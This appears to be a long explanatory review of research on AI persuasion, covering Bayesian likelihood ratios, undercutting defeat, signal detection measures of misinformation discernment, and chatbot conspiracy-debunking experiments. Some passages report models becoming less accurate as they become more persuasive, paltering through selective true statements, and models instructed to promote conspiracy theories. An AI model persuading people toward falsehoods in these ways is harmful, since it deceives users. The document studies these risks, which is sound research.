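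The judge could do better by announcing that she will convict only when she is at least 90% sure, and keeping her word. The prosecutor's investigation can then implicate only 3 innocent people along with the 30 guilty ones, because a fourth would bring the probability of guilt below 90%. He still gets 33 convictions, more than the 30 that complete evidence would bring, so he has no reason to give up. But the judge is now right about 97 defendants out of 100. To get this result, she must be willing to acquit someone who is 60% likely to be guilty, which looks like a mistake in any single case. The rule works because the prosecutor changes his investigation in response to it, and against a persuader who doesn't adapt, she would just be ignoring evidence.

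### Methods that favour the truth

In these terms, the methods of argument that Scott Alexander calls symmetric have a likelihood ratio of 1, and asymmetric ones, such as logical debate, have a ratio above 1. Alexander limits his claim that debate favours the truth to ideal conditions, where everyone is "charitable and intelligent and wise", and allows that such conditions may never occur. *Asymmetric Weapons*, a wiki entry on the rationality forum LessWrong, quotes this qualification in full.

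Careful logic protects a listener from false conclusions only as far as they can check the premises. A valid argument guarantees a true conclusion only when its premises are true, and people often reason validly from false premises to false conclusions. Someone who is falsely told that a camera set for a bright surface would still record stars, and correctly told that the lunar photographs show none, can reason without error to the conclusion that NASA took the pictures in a studio.

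Davis Kingsley, cited on LessWrong, also warns that a method can favour the wrong side. Television advertising, for example, favours whoever has more money, and shouting favours whoever is loudest. In such cases the ratio may fall below 1, and being convinced becomes evidence against the claim. Time limits can have this effect. A short public debate about the Moon landings favours the hoax theorist, because it takes five seconds to say that the flag is waving and perhaps a minute to explain the horizontal rod that held it out. A written conversation with a chatbot has no such limit, which is one reason to expect true claims to do better there.

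However, someone who is willing to lie can use every argument an honest persuader could and can also invent others. Competition between persuaders may encourage this. Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues found in *Science* that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Developers who select models for persuasiveness could therefore unintentionally lower the ratio.

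### When it is sensible to ignore a good argument

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay first published in 2013, Alexander describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos* as a young man. The book proposed a radically different chronology of the ancient world, and he found it obviously correct. He then read the rebuttals and could not believe he had been so foolish. The replies to the rebuttals convinced him again, and this continued for several rounds.

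Reading other fringe historians ended the cycle. Each seemed to have overwhelming evidence, but their theories contradicted one another. Noah's Flood could not have been a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a lost Ice Age civilisation. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the professors of archaeology. If someone now offers him a brilliant new theory of the Early Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes sense but refuse to change his mind. He calls this "the correct Bayesian action" because, if false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, being convinced by an argument is not evidence that it is true.

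Alexander could use the contradictory theories to estimate his own likelihood ratio. If five incompatible theories each convince a reader, at least four of them are false, so the reader's P(convinced if false) must be high. A chatbot makes it easy to run the same test. Someone who finds its case for a claim convincing can open a new conversation, ask for the best case against, and see whether that convinces them too. If it does, neither reaction is much evidence about the claim. The test is imperfect because a model may refuse one of the requests or answer it less thoroughly, and someone who has already made up their mind may not consider the second case fairly.

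How probable a claim is after an argument also depends on how probable it was before. An argument with a ratio of 5 raises a claim's probability from 50% to 83%, but from 1% to only about 5%. Someone who hears a persuasive case that Venus was recently a comet can treat it as evidence and still be almost certain that the claim is wrong.

Alexander trusts his own reasoning on most subjects and ignores arguments only in fields that he knows little about and that are notorious for misleading arguments. But he thinks less educated people are right to ignore arguments more widely, since almost any politician or dishonest salesman could out-argue them. He suggests that engineers may be over-represented among terrorists partly because clever people with little experience of losing arguments are more likely to act on a clever argument for violence. Doctors, by contrast, have learned to ignore exciting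 new studies, many of which turn out to be wrong, until other institutions have reviewed them.

The policy protects whatever a person already believes. Alexander points out that in some circles, the claim that astrology doesn't work sounds weird. A person who is 80% sure that NASA faked the moon landings could read his essay, decide that clever chatbots can prove anything, and stay at 80%. If all the participants in the debunking experiments had done this, none of them would have changed their minds. Alexander escaped this problem by deferring to archaeologists, so he ultimately relied on a judgement about whom to trust. Anyone can make such a judgement, but it can also be wrong.

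Society would also lose something if everyone adopted the policy. Alexander is glad that some people never learn it, because only they can discover that a basic assumption is mistaken and persuade others to consider the possibility. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a survey of problems that rapid AI progress might create, lists "stubbornness against persuasion" alongside super-persuasion as a danger. People's ethical and political beliefs are already hard to change, even when they have no counterargument. If fear of manipulation makes them more stubborn, they may benefit little from AI systems that could help them reason, even when those systems are honest.

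### Could persuasive AI undermine argument itself?

Alexander's problem was confined to subjects like ancient history, but Deller (2026) argues in *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* that it could spread to beliefs formed through argument generally. Deller's premises are that AI will become far more persuasive than humans within our lifetimes, and that technical difficulties in training make it plausible that such systems will not be reliably truthful. If both are right, people will often meet highly convincing arguments for false conclusions, and knowing this will weaken their justification for believing what arguments convince them of.

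Philosophers call this kind of weakening undercutting defeat. The evidence suggests that the reasons for a belief are unreliable, whereas in rebutting defeat it suggests that the belief is false. In John Pollock's standard example, a person sees an object that looks red and then learns that red lights are shining on it. They have no reason to think that the object is another colour, but its appearance no longer supports the belief that it is red. Similarly, a listener who learns that a chatbot is equally convincing about falsehoods should return to what they thought before the conversation, without becoming more doubtful of its claim than they were then.

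When readers can't tell which arguments an AI wrote, being convinced by an argument written without AI can also become weaker evidence that it is true. This can happen even if people argue as well as they did before. Suppose arguments written by people have the ratio of 5 from the first worked case, and arguments written by AI have the ratio of 1.14 from the other. If one argument in ten comes from an AI, a convincing argument should raise a reader's belief from 50% to 77% instead of 83%. If half do, it should raise that belief to only 62%.

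Deller also expects persuasive AI to intensify motivated reasoning, which is looking for reasons to believe what one wants to believe. People used to have to find or invent those reasons themselves. Now they can ask a chatbot for an excellent case for any comforting belief, and its quality may hide the fact that they would have asked for it even if the belief were false.

McKenna doubts both that AI will become overwhelmingly persuasive and that its arguments deserve special suspicion. People evolved to watch for signs that a speaker is untrustworthy, which may limit how far any technology can move them. And although models make errors, people also lie, exaggerate and get things wrong. Without grounds for thinking AI much less reliable than people, McKenna sees nothing irrational in being persuaded by its reasons. (McKenna's main worry is political, that a few powerful owners of AI could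 come to supply most of the arguments people hear.)

The arithmetic supports McKenna on one point, since the likelihood ratio depends on how reliable a source is, not on whether it is human. It also shows that Deller's argument relies more on its premise about truthfulness than on its premise about persuasive power. If an extremely persuasive system failed to convince people whenever it argued for something false, being convinced by it would be stronger evidence of truth. But McKenna's comparison sets aside deliberate misuse, which is where the human and artificial cases differ most. Convincing human liars are scarce and can each talk to only so many people, while an operator can now use AI to get thousands of convincing arguments for a falsehood.

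Noah Birnbaum applies this worry to experts. At present, when an argument in their own subject persuades experts, they can treat that as fairly good evidence, because bad arguments seldom convince them. This lets them take strange new ideas seriously, which is how many fields make progress. Most non-experts can't treat being persuaded as good evidence, and they are partly right to resist new arguments. If AI could convince experts regardless of the truth, experts would have to become as resistant as everyone else. In the worked examples, their ratio would drop from 5 to near 1.

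Human judgement would still matter even though an AI capable of this would probably know more than human experts. Someone would have to decide whether to believe the AI, and its greater knowledge would help them only if it was also honest. The threat is greater for philosophers and historians, who often have little except whether an argument seems good to help them judge it. Mathematicians can go on accepting surprising results as long as there are proofs to check, and chemists can repeat experiments.

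### Checking sources and keeping records

Deller's argument looks weaker when listeners have evidence beyond what the chatbot tells them. They can check its sources, and they or others can record how often it is right. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, proposes that some AI systems qualify as "Artificial Epistemic Authorities" because of their demonstrated reliability. If a chatbot has argued for the true side in 95 out of 100 comparable cases, the fact that it takes a side favors that side by a likelihood ratio of about 19, whatever its arguments would be worth as evidence on their own.

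Checking sources is a good defence against invented facts but works less well against paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are each true. The judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example could verify every word of the prosecutor's report and would still convict 30 innocent people, because the problem is which investigation the prosecutor chose. To detect selective evidence, a listener has to find out what the persuader left out, and someone new to the subject doesn't know what to look for.

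Establishing a good track record takes more cases than people might expect. If a chatbot has been right about 20 claims in a row, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 14%. Lowering that figure to 1% takes about 300 correct answers in a row. The cases must also resemble the one in question because, as Magnus pointed out, a chatbot's reliability varies with the topic and can change when its developers update it. On many ethical and political questions, nobody can compile a record because there are no agreed answers to compare with the chatbot's.

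Stafford expects users to abandon models that mislead them, but even where a model's record is available, users have to notice and remember its mistakes. Landes and colleagues (2026), in the journal *Cognition*, studied how people respond to an LLM's advice on everyday moral dilemmas. Their results suggest that people decided whether to defer to each response separately, without relying on the model's past performance. Good reasons made the advice no more persuasive than no reasons, although bad reasons could make it less persuasive. People may keep better track of a chatbot's record on factual questions, where a mistake about a train time or a recipe soon becomes obvious. But someone misled about the Moon landings, which are also a factual question, may never run into anything that reveals the mistake.

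## How can a study tell persuasion apart from better reasoning?

If people rate a Moon-hoax theory 15 points lower on average after talking to a chatbot, the drop doesn't show whether they deferred to the chatbot, weighed its evidence, grew tired of arguing, or became more suspicious of everything they read. Researchers need other measurements to tell these explanations apart.

*Just the Facts*, by Costello and colleagues, considers four kinds of explanation for the success of debunking conversations: the facts and arguments, the AI's apparent authority, the back-and-forth of conversation, and the way the study measured belief. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, object that most experiments on AI persuasion record only short-term changes in attitude. If participants defer to an AI's authority,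 researchers may credit its arguments with an effect that comes from participants' assumptions about AI.

A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the average change in belief but doesn't show what caused it. More accurate beliefs don't show that people are reasoning better either. Almost all the claims in debunking experiments are false, so someone who started doubting every claim, true or false, would seem to have improved.

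### Telling discernment from suspicion

Psychologists separate these two changes with signal detection theory, which Stafford traces in *Helping people spot misinformation* to studies of radar operators in the Second World War. An operator had to decide whether a blip was a plane or static. One who reported every blip would never miss a plane but would show no skill at telling planes from static. Similarly, a reader who calls every headline fake will catch all the fake ones but show no skill at telling them from real ones.

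The theory assumes that each headline gives the reader an impression of how fake it seems. Fake headlines seem more fake than real ones on average, but the two kinds overlap. The reader calls a headline fake when the impression passes a threshold. Discernment depends on how far apart the two kinds seem, and response bias depends on where the reader sets the threshold.

To estimate both, researchers need the share of fake items that people call fake (hits) and the share of true items that people call fake (false alarms). They then calculate:

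d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −(z(hits) + z(false alarms)) / 2

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of 0 means people can't tell fake items from true ones, and a higher d′ means better discernment. c is positive when people lean towards "true" and negative when they lean towards "fake".

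Suppose people take a course on spotting fake news, with a test before and after in which half the items are fake.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Fake items called fake (hits) | 60% | 75% |
| True items called fake (false alarms) | 30% | 45% |
| d′ | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| c | 0.14 | −0.27 |
| Correct answers overall | 65% | 65% |

For the first test, z(60%) is 0.253 and z(30%) is −0.524. Their difference gives a d′ of 0.78, and half their sum, with the sign reversed, gives a c of 0.14. Belief in fake items later fell from 40% to 25%, but belief in true items also fell, from 70% to 55%, and people gave no more correct answers than before. They became more suspicious, with almost no gain in discernment. A researcher who tested only fake items would report just the first drop.

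Outside the test, the course would probably do harm, because most news is true. If these people read 1,000 stories, 100 of them fake, they would reject 15 more fake stories than before the course, but also 135 more true ones.

Extra suspicion can help people who believe nearly everything, but they don't seem to be typical. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined results from 67 articles, covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries, and found that people were already better at recognising false news as false than true news as true.

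### The dispute over inoculation games

Researchers had this problem before they tested chatbots. In the online game *Bad News*, which takes about 15 minutes, players build a following by spreading misinformation with techniques such as impersonation and emotional language. Its designers hoped that a weakened dose of these techniques would protect players later, as a vaccine does. Several studies reported that players got better at spotting misinformation.

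Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed five of these studies in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*. The studies covered *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, a similar game about COVID-19. Some of the original researchers had collected ratings of true items but left them out of their main analysis or their paper.

Participants rated each item from 1 to 7, so Modirrousta-Galian and Higham calculated hits and false alarms at each point on the scale. They measured discernment by the area under the resulting curve, which is roughly the chance that a person rates a random true item above a random fake one. This method needs fewer assumptions than d′ about how the impressions are distributed. Compared with control groups who played Tetris or nothing, the games improved discernment by 0.08 standard deviations, not statistically distinguishable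 from zero, and increased the tendency to rate everything as false by 0.41.

The original researchers did sometimes test true items. The first study of *Bad News* found that belief fell clearly for fake items and hardly at all for true ones. Better discernment could explain this, but extra suspicion can produce a similar pattern. Suppose people believe 98% of true items and 50% of fake ones, and then raise their threshold for believing anything by half a standard deviation. They now believe 94% of the true items and 31% of the fake ones, although their d′, which measures how well they tell the two apart, is unchanged. Belief in true items hardly falls because most of them are convincing enough to pass the higher threshold. In that first study, the true items came from major news events, while the researchers had invented the fake ones.

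Later experiments mostly supported the reanalysis. In *Mixed news about the Bad News Game*, Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023) ran four replications with more true tweets and found that the game reduced belief in those almost as much as in false ones. One study of 1,002 people in India had found a clear gain in discernment, but everyone saw the same set of headlines before the game and a different set afterwards, which may have been easier to judge. In *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham repeated the test with 150 Indian participants, swapped the two sets for half of them, and found no significant change in discernment. But people who saw the headlines in the original order didn't improve either, so the order alone may not explain the earlier result.

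Researchers who develop inoculation games responded in part by adding feedback. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024) had players also rate headlines and learn whether they were right. A week later, these players judged both real news and misinformation more accurately than people who had only played the game. Because both groups had played, the difference is evidence for the feedback rather than for the game.

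The other response was a much larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025). It covered 33 experiments on games and videos, with 37,025 participants, and found that inoculation improved discernment without increasing suspicion. Stafford finds this fairly persuasive but points out that all the data came from the research group's own studies. If those studies shared a flaw, such as fake items that were unrealistically easy to spot, adding more of them would not remove it. A preprint, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, analyzed 30 experiments with 30,530 participants and reached the opposite conclusion, that inoculation made people stricter without improving their discernment.

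Researchers therefore still dispute whether inoculation works, but both sides now measure discernment and response bias separately. These measures can also detect real learning. In *An Inductive Learning Intervention to Improve News Veracity Discernment*, Modirrousta-Galian, Seabrooke and colleagues (2026) had people study labelled headlines and then practise classifying others, with immediate feedback and no rules to memorise. Discernment improved in two of the three experiments, although the evidence was strong in only one.

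The same distinction applies to training meant to protect people from persuasive AI. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes a course that reduced participants' odds of being persuaded. That is good only if they still listen when an AI has something useful to tell them, so the researchers also checked whether participants were distinguishing helpful persuasion from manipulative persuasion, and found some signs that they were.

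### Have the same persuader argue both sides

Researchers can use signal detection theory to measure whether people have become better at telling true claims from false ones, but not to find out what changed their minds about a particular claim. For that, they have to vary the conversation, as Costello, Pelrine and colleagues did when they randomly assigned a model to argue for or against a conspiracy theory. They chose participants who were unsure about the conspiracy theory because committed believers and sceptics differ in many other ways, which would have made it hard to compare the effects of arguing for and against it.

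If listeners are good at weighing arguments, they should change their beliefs more when the persuader argues for a true claim than for a false one. Researchers call this difference a truth advantage. If there is none, the persuader's method is symmetric in Scott Alexander's sense, meaning it works equally well for true and false claims.

However, a truth advantage may come from how the two sides are argued rather than from how the listener reasons. A model may refuse to argue for a falsehood or argue for it weakly, so the researchers checked how often theirs attempted to persuade. In the first experiment, it did so in 97% of conversations when arguing for the theory and 98% when arguing against it. Even if a model argues equally hard for both sides, there may be more detail to offer for the true one, and a listener who defers to whoever sounds better informed will then favour the truth without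 weighing the arguments.

The design also requires researchers to know which side is true. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the participants' theories as false and 2% as true, so here arguing against a theory nearly always meant arguing for the truth. On many political questions, researchers have no way to establish which side is true. An experiment can still show that a model persuades people in both directions, but not whether it is more persuasive when it argues for the true side.

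### Take away the evidence

If people are deferring to the chatbot, its verdict should persuade them even without reasons. Costello and colleagues tested this by telling a model to persuade participants without using evidence, counterarguments or reasoning. The model still told them that their theory was false. This substantially weakened the effect, so the verdict alone can't explain most of it. Other versions of the experiment roughly halved the length of the replies or replaced the conversation with a single message, among other changes.

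A feature of a chatbot, such as its friendliness, mattered if removing it weakens the effect. If removing it changes nothing, the feature was unnecessary, but it may still have helped persuade some people, because someone who would have been persuaded by a friendly chatbot might be persuaded by a well-informed one instead.

Removing the evidence may also make the chatbot seem ignorant or evasive, and people may trust it less for that. People can respond to the appearance of evidence without judging its quality. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between groups of human and AI persuaders, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

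A stricter experiment would keep the number of claims constant and vary their quality. Half the participants might read a correct explanation of why no stars appear in photographs taken on the Moon, and the other half a confident but incoherent one. If both were equally persuasive, the effect would come from text that looks like evidence rather than from the participants' ability to evaluate it.

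### Change who seems to be speaking

Goel's experiment varied only the label on the source, so any difference between the groups must have come from the label. If a label makes no difference, the belief change probably doesn't depend on people deferring to that kind of source.

But people may also start deferring during the conversation because the chatbot writes fluently and seems knowledgeable, and changing the label won't reveal this. An expert label may also make people read the arguments more carefully instead of deferring. Varying the quality of the arguments as well would help separate deference from careful reading. People who defer should accept weak arguments almost as readily as strong ones, whereas people who read more carefully should be better at telling them apart.

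The AI label could also make some people defer and others resist, in which case its average effect could be close to zero even though it affects nearly everyone. Wardle and colleagues draw on an analysis of transcripts from the 2024 debunking experiments, in which some participants dismissed the chatbot as gullible or naive, with one complaining that it interpreted "everything as sunshine and rainbows".

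### Test new claims without the AI

The most direct test of whether people reason better is to measure transfer, by comparing how well they and a control group judge new claims on their own.

A study that tests people on new claims must include some true ones. In exploratory analyses, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that talking someone out of one conspiracy theory also lowered their belief in others, while talking them into one raised it. The first result could mean that participants applied better reasoning to the other theories, but they may just have become less inclined to believe in conspiracies. A better test would mix false theories with conspiracies that really happened, such as the Watergate cover-up. People whose judgement had improved would reject more of the false theories and still accept the real conspiracies.

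A good test also needs plenty of claims. Seabrooke and colleagues point out that many studies of *Bad News*, including their own, used very few headlines. Each of their tests had six fake headlines and only two true ones, so one unusual true headline could change the result.

People's discernment may improve without their becoming more skilled. In *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, paying people for correct answers improved their discernment, presumably because they tried harder. A conversation that made people more careful for an hour could have the same effect. And if someone does no better on other claims, that doesn't show they reasoned badly about the original one, since understanding a claim helps mainly with similar ones.

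### Compare the shift with careful deliberation

A persuader may move people in the right direction but too far, or not far enough. Researchers could check this by giving a separate, randomly chosen group plenty of time, balanced material and the chance to question people on both sides, then comparing that group's final beliefs with those of the persuaded group.

Suppose both groups start at 80% belief that the Moon landings were a hoax. If the chatbot group ends at 40% and the deliberating group at 15%, the chatbot has moved people part of the way towards the conclusion they would have reached by thinking it through. Now suppose both groups start at 80% support for a disputed tax, and the chatbot group ends at 40% but the deliberating group at 75%. In this case, the chatbot has led people to a conclusion they would not have reached by thinking it through.

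However, two groups can reach the same average in different ways, so a match doesn't show that the chatbot group deliberated. The benchmark also depends on who chose the material and whether it was balanced, and people who deliberate carefully can still be wrong.

### Follow-up tests

Researchers can add follow-up tests to any of these designs. The simplest is to ask people again weeks later, which shows whether they were only being agreeable or giving in for the moment. But a change can last without resting on reasons, because people may remember the conclusion and forget the argument. Repeated testing can also prolong an effect. In the experiments that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed, the suspicion caused by *Bad News* was still present after 13 weeks in players who had taken several tests. It had disappeared by the ninth week in players who had not been tested since the first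 day. A careful study would therefore give some participants no follow-up tests before the final one.

Another test is to give people a counterargument. After their model had promoted a conspiracy theory, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told participants that it had misled them and used a second conversation to rebut its false claims. This more than reversed the effect, which shows that the new beliefs were not fixed, but people who simply agreed with whoever spoke last would also have changed their minds. To tell whether people are reasoning or just agreeing, researchers could give some a sound counterargument and others a misleading one. People who understand the subject should change their minds more for the sound one.

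Researchers can also ask people to reconstruct the reasons for their new belief, preferably days later and without the transcript. Adding a similar case, such as the floodlit stadium, makes it harder to succeed by memorising the chatbot's words. A control group should answer the same questions, since some people will already have known the reasons.

Poor explanations don't prove poor judgement, however. Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues cite a study in which 327 American adults judged headlines and said how they had decided each time. They reported using a rule they could describe in only 6% of cases, yet they told true headlines from false ones much better than chance. People can also repeat a good explanation without being able to use it.

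| Design | Result to look for | Explanation it counts against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same persuader argues both sides | People move further towards the truth | The persuader works equally well whatever the truth | Whether listeners weighed the arguments or the true side just sounded better informed |
| Remove the evidence | The effect shrinks | The verdict or a friendly manner is enough | Whether people judged the evidence or were impressed by its quantity |
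| Change the apparent source | The effect stays the same | People defer to the label | Deference that develops during the conversation |
| Test new true and false claims without the AI | d′ rises compared with a control group | People only accepted one conclusion or became more suspicious | Whether they gained skill or tried harder |
| Compare with careful deliberation | Final beliefs are similar | The persuader pushed people further than careful thought would | Whether they got there by reasoning |
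| Ask again weeks later | The change lasts | People gave in only for the moment | Whether they remember the reasons |
| Present sound and misleading counterarguments | People respond more to the sound ones | People agree with whoever spoke last | Whether they would do as well on another subject |
| Ask for the reasons and a similar case | People can explain both, and a control group can't | People accepted the conclusion without understanding it | Whether they will use what they understand |

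## What moves people in conversations with AI: evidence, trust or volume?

A chatbot arguing against a conspiracy theory supplies relevant evidence, seems knowledgeable and impartial, and writes faster than any person can type. Any of these could explain why people change their minds. Researchers have tried to separate their effects, mostly by building on the debunking experiments that Costello, Pennycook and Rand published in 2024.

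### The original result and its correction

Many psychologists thought that people held conspiracy theories to satisfy needs such as certainty, control or belonging to a group, and that counterevidence did nothing to meet those needs. Costello and colleagues suspected that debunking usually failed simply because standard rebuttals missed much of what convinced each person. Believers often know more about their theory than the people who argue with them, and two believers in the same theory may have quite different reasons for it. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which could respond to each participant's own reasons.

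Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% on average and stayed down. A professional fact-checker reviewed 128 claims from a sample of the model's conversations and rated 127 true and one misleading.

The researchers later learned that some of the published figures were hard to reproduce from their public data. They found that they had not applied the screening rules as the article described, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the dataset. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* alerted readers while the journal *Science* evaluated a corrected analysis. According to the researchers, the corrected results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

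In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted corrected data. Their main analyses now cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and the average reduction in belief is still about 20%. The often-quoted effects of 16.8 and 12.3 points come from the original analysis, so they are best treated as approximate.

Other experiments support the main finding. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced it in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. For *Just the Facts*, the original team repeated the standard conversation with new participants and a newer model, GPT-5.2. These conversations lowered belief by 13.1 points more than conversations about an unrelated topic.

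### Removing one ingredient at a time

In the first experiment of *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues had 1,290 believers discuss their theory with GPT-4. One group had the standard conversation, and each of the others differed from it in one feature of the conversation or of how belief was measured. In the second experiment, 903 believers had the standard conversation, received a single message answering their reasons, or had an unrelated conversation. Average belief at the start was just over 80 in both experiments.

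| Experiment | Version | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| 1 | AI told to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| 1 | AI told to keep its replies as short as possible | 13.8 |
| 1 | Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| 1 | Participants warned that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| 1 | Participants rated a statement that left out their evidence | 13.3 |
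| 1 | Participants gave their first rating before setting out their evidence | 10.3 |
| 1 | AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| 2 | Standard conversation | 14.6 |
| 2 | One tailored message | 11.8 |
| 2 | Unrelated conversation | 1.4 |

Only the version without evidence was clearly weaker than the standard conversation. Among people who started above the midpoint of the scale, 5.7% finished below it after the version without evidence, compared with 16.5% after the standard conversation. The relative gap may be a little wider than the averages suggest, because the first experiment had no control group, and in the second, belief fell by 1.4 points even when people talked about something else. After subtracting 1.4 from both averages, the effect of persuasion without evidence is about a quarter of the standard effect.

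When told not to use evidence, the model used analogies, stories and emotional appeals. In 91% of its first messages, it asked people to think about those affected by the events, such as the victims and first responders of 9/11. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other groups.

Costello and colleagues describe "facts" as a bundle that includes specific claims, citations and precision. They also had another model rate the persuasion strategies in the conversations. Belief fell further when the AI gave more factual rebuttals or cited more sources and experts. Building rapport and telling stories made little difference, and one version of the analysis linked appeals to harm and empathy with slightly smaller changes in belief. These are only correlations. A theory that is easy to refute may attract more factual rebuttals and also be easier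 to give up.

Citing experts also invites deference. If a chatbot tells someone that space historians agree that the Moon landings happened, and the person changes their mind for that reason, they are deferring to the historians, even if they have no particular respect for AI.

Participants mostly credited the facts and logic. Among those whose belief fell, far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. But someone who deferred to the chatbot because it seemed to know a lot might also say that its facts had convinced them.

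### What the small differences could hide

Warnings, politeness and the other features may have had effects that the first experiment missed. Each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the standard effect, so smaller differences could easily have gone unnoticed. For example, warning people that the AI would try to change their minds weakened the effect by an estimated 1.8 points, but the plausible range ran from 6.1 points weaker to 2.5 points stronger.

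Costello and colleagues make the narrower claim that none of these features is necessary for a large effect, and their data support it well. They estimate a probability of at least 97% that each version, except the one without evidence, kept at least half of the standard effect.

However, features with small individual effects could still matter together. If apparent neutrality, a friendly tone and long replies each accounted for 2 points of the 10.9-point fall, this experiment would probably have missed all three, even though together they would explain more than half of it. The researchers removed only one feature at a time, so they did not test the effect of removing several together.

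In the second, more precise experiment, the single message kept an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect, with a plausible range from 58% to 101%. A chatbot therefore doesn't need several rounds to persuade people, though the chance to reply may help.

### Trusting the speaker

People who trusted AI more were persuaded only slightly more, which suggests that respect for AI was not the main reason people changed their minds. Costello and colleagues combined their second experiment with the two from 2024, for a total of 2,594 people who had rated their trust in AI on a seven-point scale. Each extra point of trust was associated with 2.1 more points of persuasion. People with fairly low trust, one standard deviation below average, still lowered their belief by 10.7 points more than the control group.

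Even this modest link doesn't necessarily mean that people accepted the chatbot's verdict without thinking. Someone who believes the Moon landings were faked can work out for themselves that a flag held up by a rod doesn't need wind to stay spread out, but they first have to trust the chatbot that there was a rod, or look it up. Weighing evidence in a conversation usually involves trusting someone about particular facts. A person who distrusts AI will accept fewer of those facts, so they have less to reason from.

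Another prediction is that people who value evidence should change their minds more. About 12 days after the conversation, participants in the first 2024 experiment completed a questionnaire on open-minded thinking, which asked, for instance, whether their beliefs mattered more than the evidence against them. Those who scored one standard deviation higher had lowered their belief by 3.7 points more. This is weak support, because in another statistical test the data fitted almost equally well with no link. The conversation could also have affected the questionnaire scores, although the persuaded and control groups scored similarly.

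Researchers can test the role of trust more directly by changing who people think they are talking to. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some of their 955 participants that they would talk to an AI and others that they would talk to an expert. All of them talked to GPT-4o, which wrote in a more human style for some than for others. Neither the label nor the style made a significant difference. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points, and belief in other poorly supported claims, such as pseudoscience, fell by 5.

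Not everyone in the "expert" group believed the label. In their comments afterwards, 45% clearly described a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result. A more basic limitation is that people also defer to experts, so the labels would make no difference if participants deferred to the AI and the expert about equally.

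Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, used less impressive human labels and did find a difference. Participants debated a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with a chatbot, which the researchers introduced as either an AI or a person (a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training). Compared with a control group, belief fell by 7.9 points under the AI label and 13.8 points under the human label, although the model had the same instructions.

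Ballot and colleagues had predicted the opposite because they expected people to be less defensive with a machine. Instead, participants rated the supposed human as more neutral and less threatening to their freedom to make up their own minds. The difference in perceived neutrality could statistically account for about two-thirds of the extra persuasion, but people may have rated a speaker as neutral because they had come to agree with it.

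A notable weakness of the comparison is that Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, about a third of everyone given that label. They did not exclude suspicious people from the AI group in the same way. If suspicious people are also harder to persuade, the exclusions would make the human label look more effective than it was. The excluded people did, however, have similar starting beliefs, ages and education to the rest.

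Both studies are evidence against the idea that chatbots persuade people because they are machines. In conversations about COVID-19, being seen as a machine seems to have been a handicap. Trust may still matter, though. People were more willing to listen when they thought they were talking to a communication student, who has no special authority on viruses, perhaps because they saw less reason to suspect an agenda.

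### Answering the person's own reasons

The single message in *Just the Facts* was written for one person and answered that person's reasons. Facts that don't do this seem to achieve much less. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) studied conspiracy theories about two shootings within days of each: the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the political activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025.

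The researchers recruited 472 people who suspected a conspiracy behind the Trump shooting and 1,042 who suspected one behind Kirk's. Some talked to a model that tried to reduce their suspicion, some read a list of the known facts, and others discussed an unrelated topic with a model. The debunking conversation lowered belief by 7.0 points more than the unrelated one after the Trump shooting and 7.5 points more after Kirk's. It beat the list of facts by 5.6 and 6.5 points, so the list lowered belief by only about a point more than the unrelated conversation.

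This shows that giving people correct information is not enough. Someone who thinks the Secret Service allowed the shooting to happen may read ten facts about the gunman and find none of them relevant. The result doesn't prove that tailoring made the difference, because a list of facts also leaves readers to draw their own conclusions.

The Trump experiment also tested what a debunker can do with few facts, since almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives at the time. The model relied less on evidence than in conversations about older theories, and more on caution, open questions and advice to use credible sources. For example, it distinguished a lack of full transparency from a deliberate cover-up. That distinction is a good reason to doubt a conspiracy, and people can assess it without trusting the AI's account of that day.

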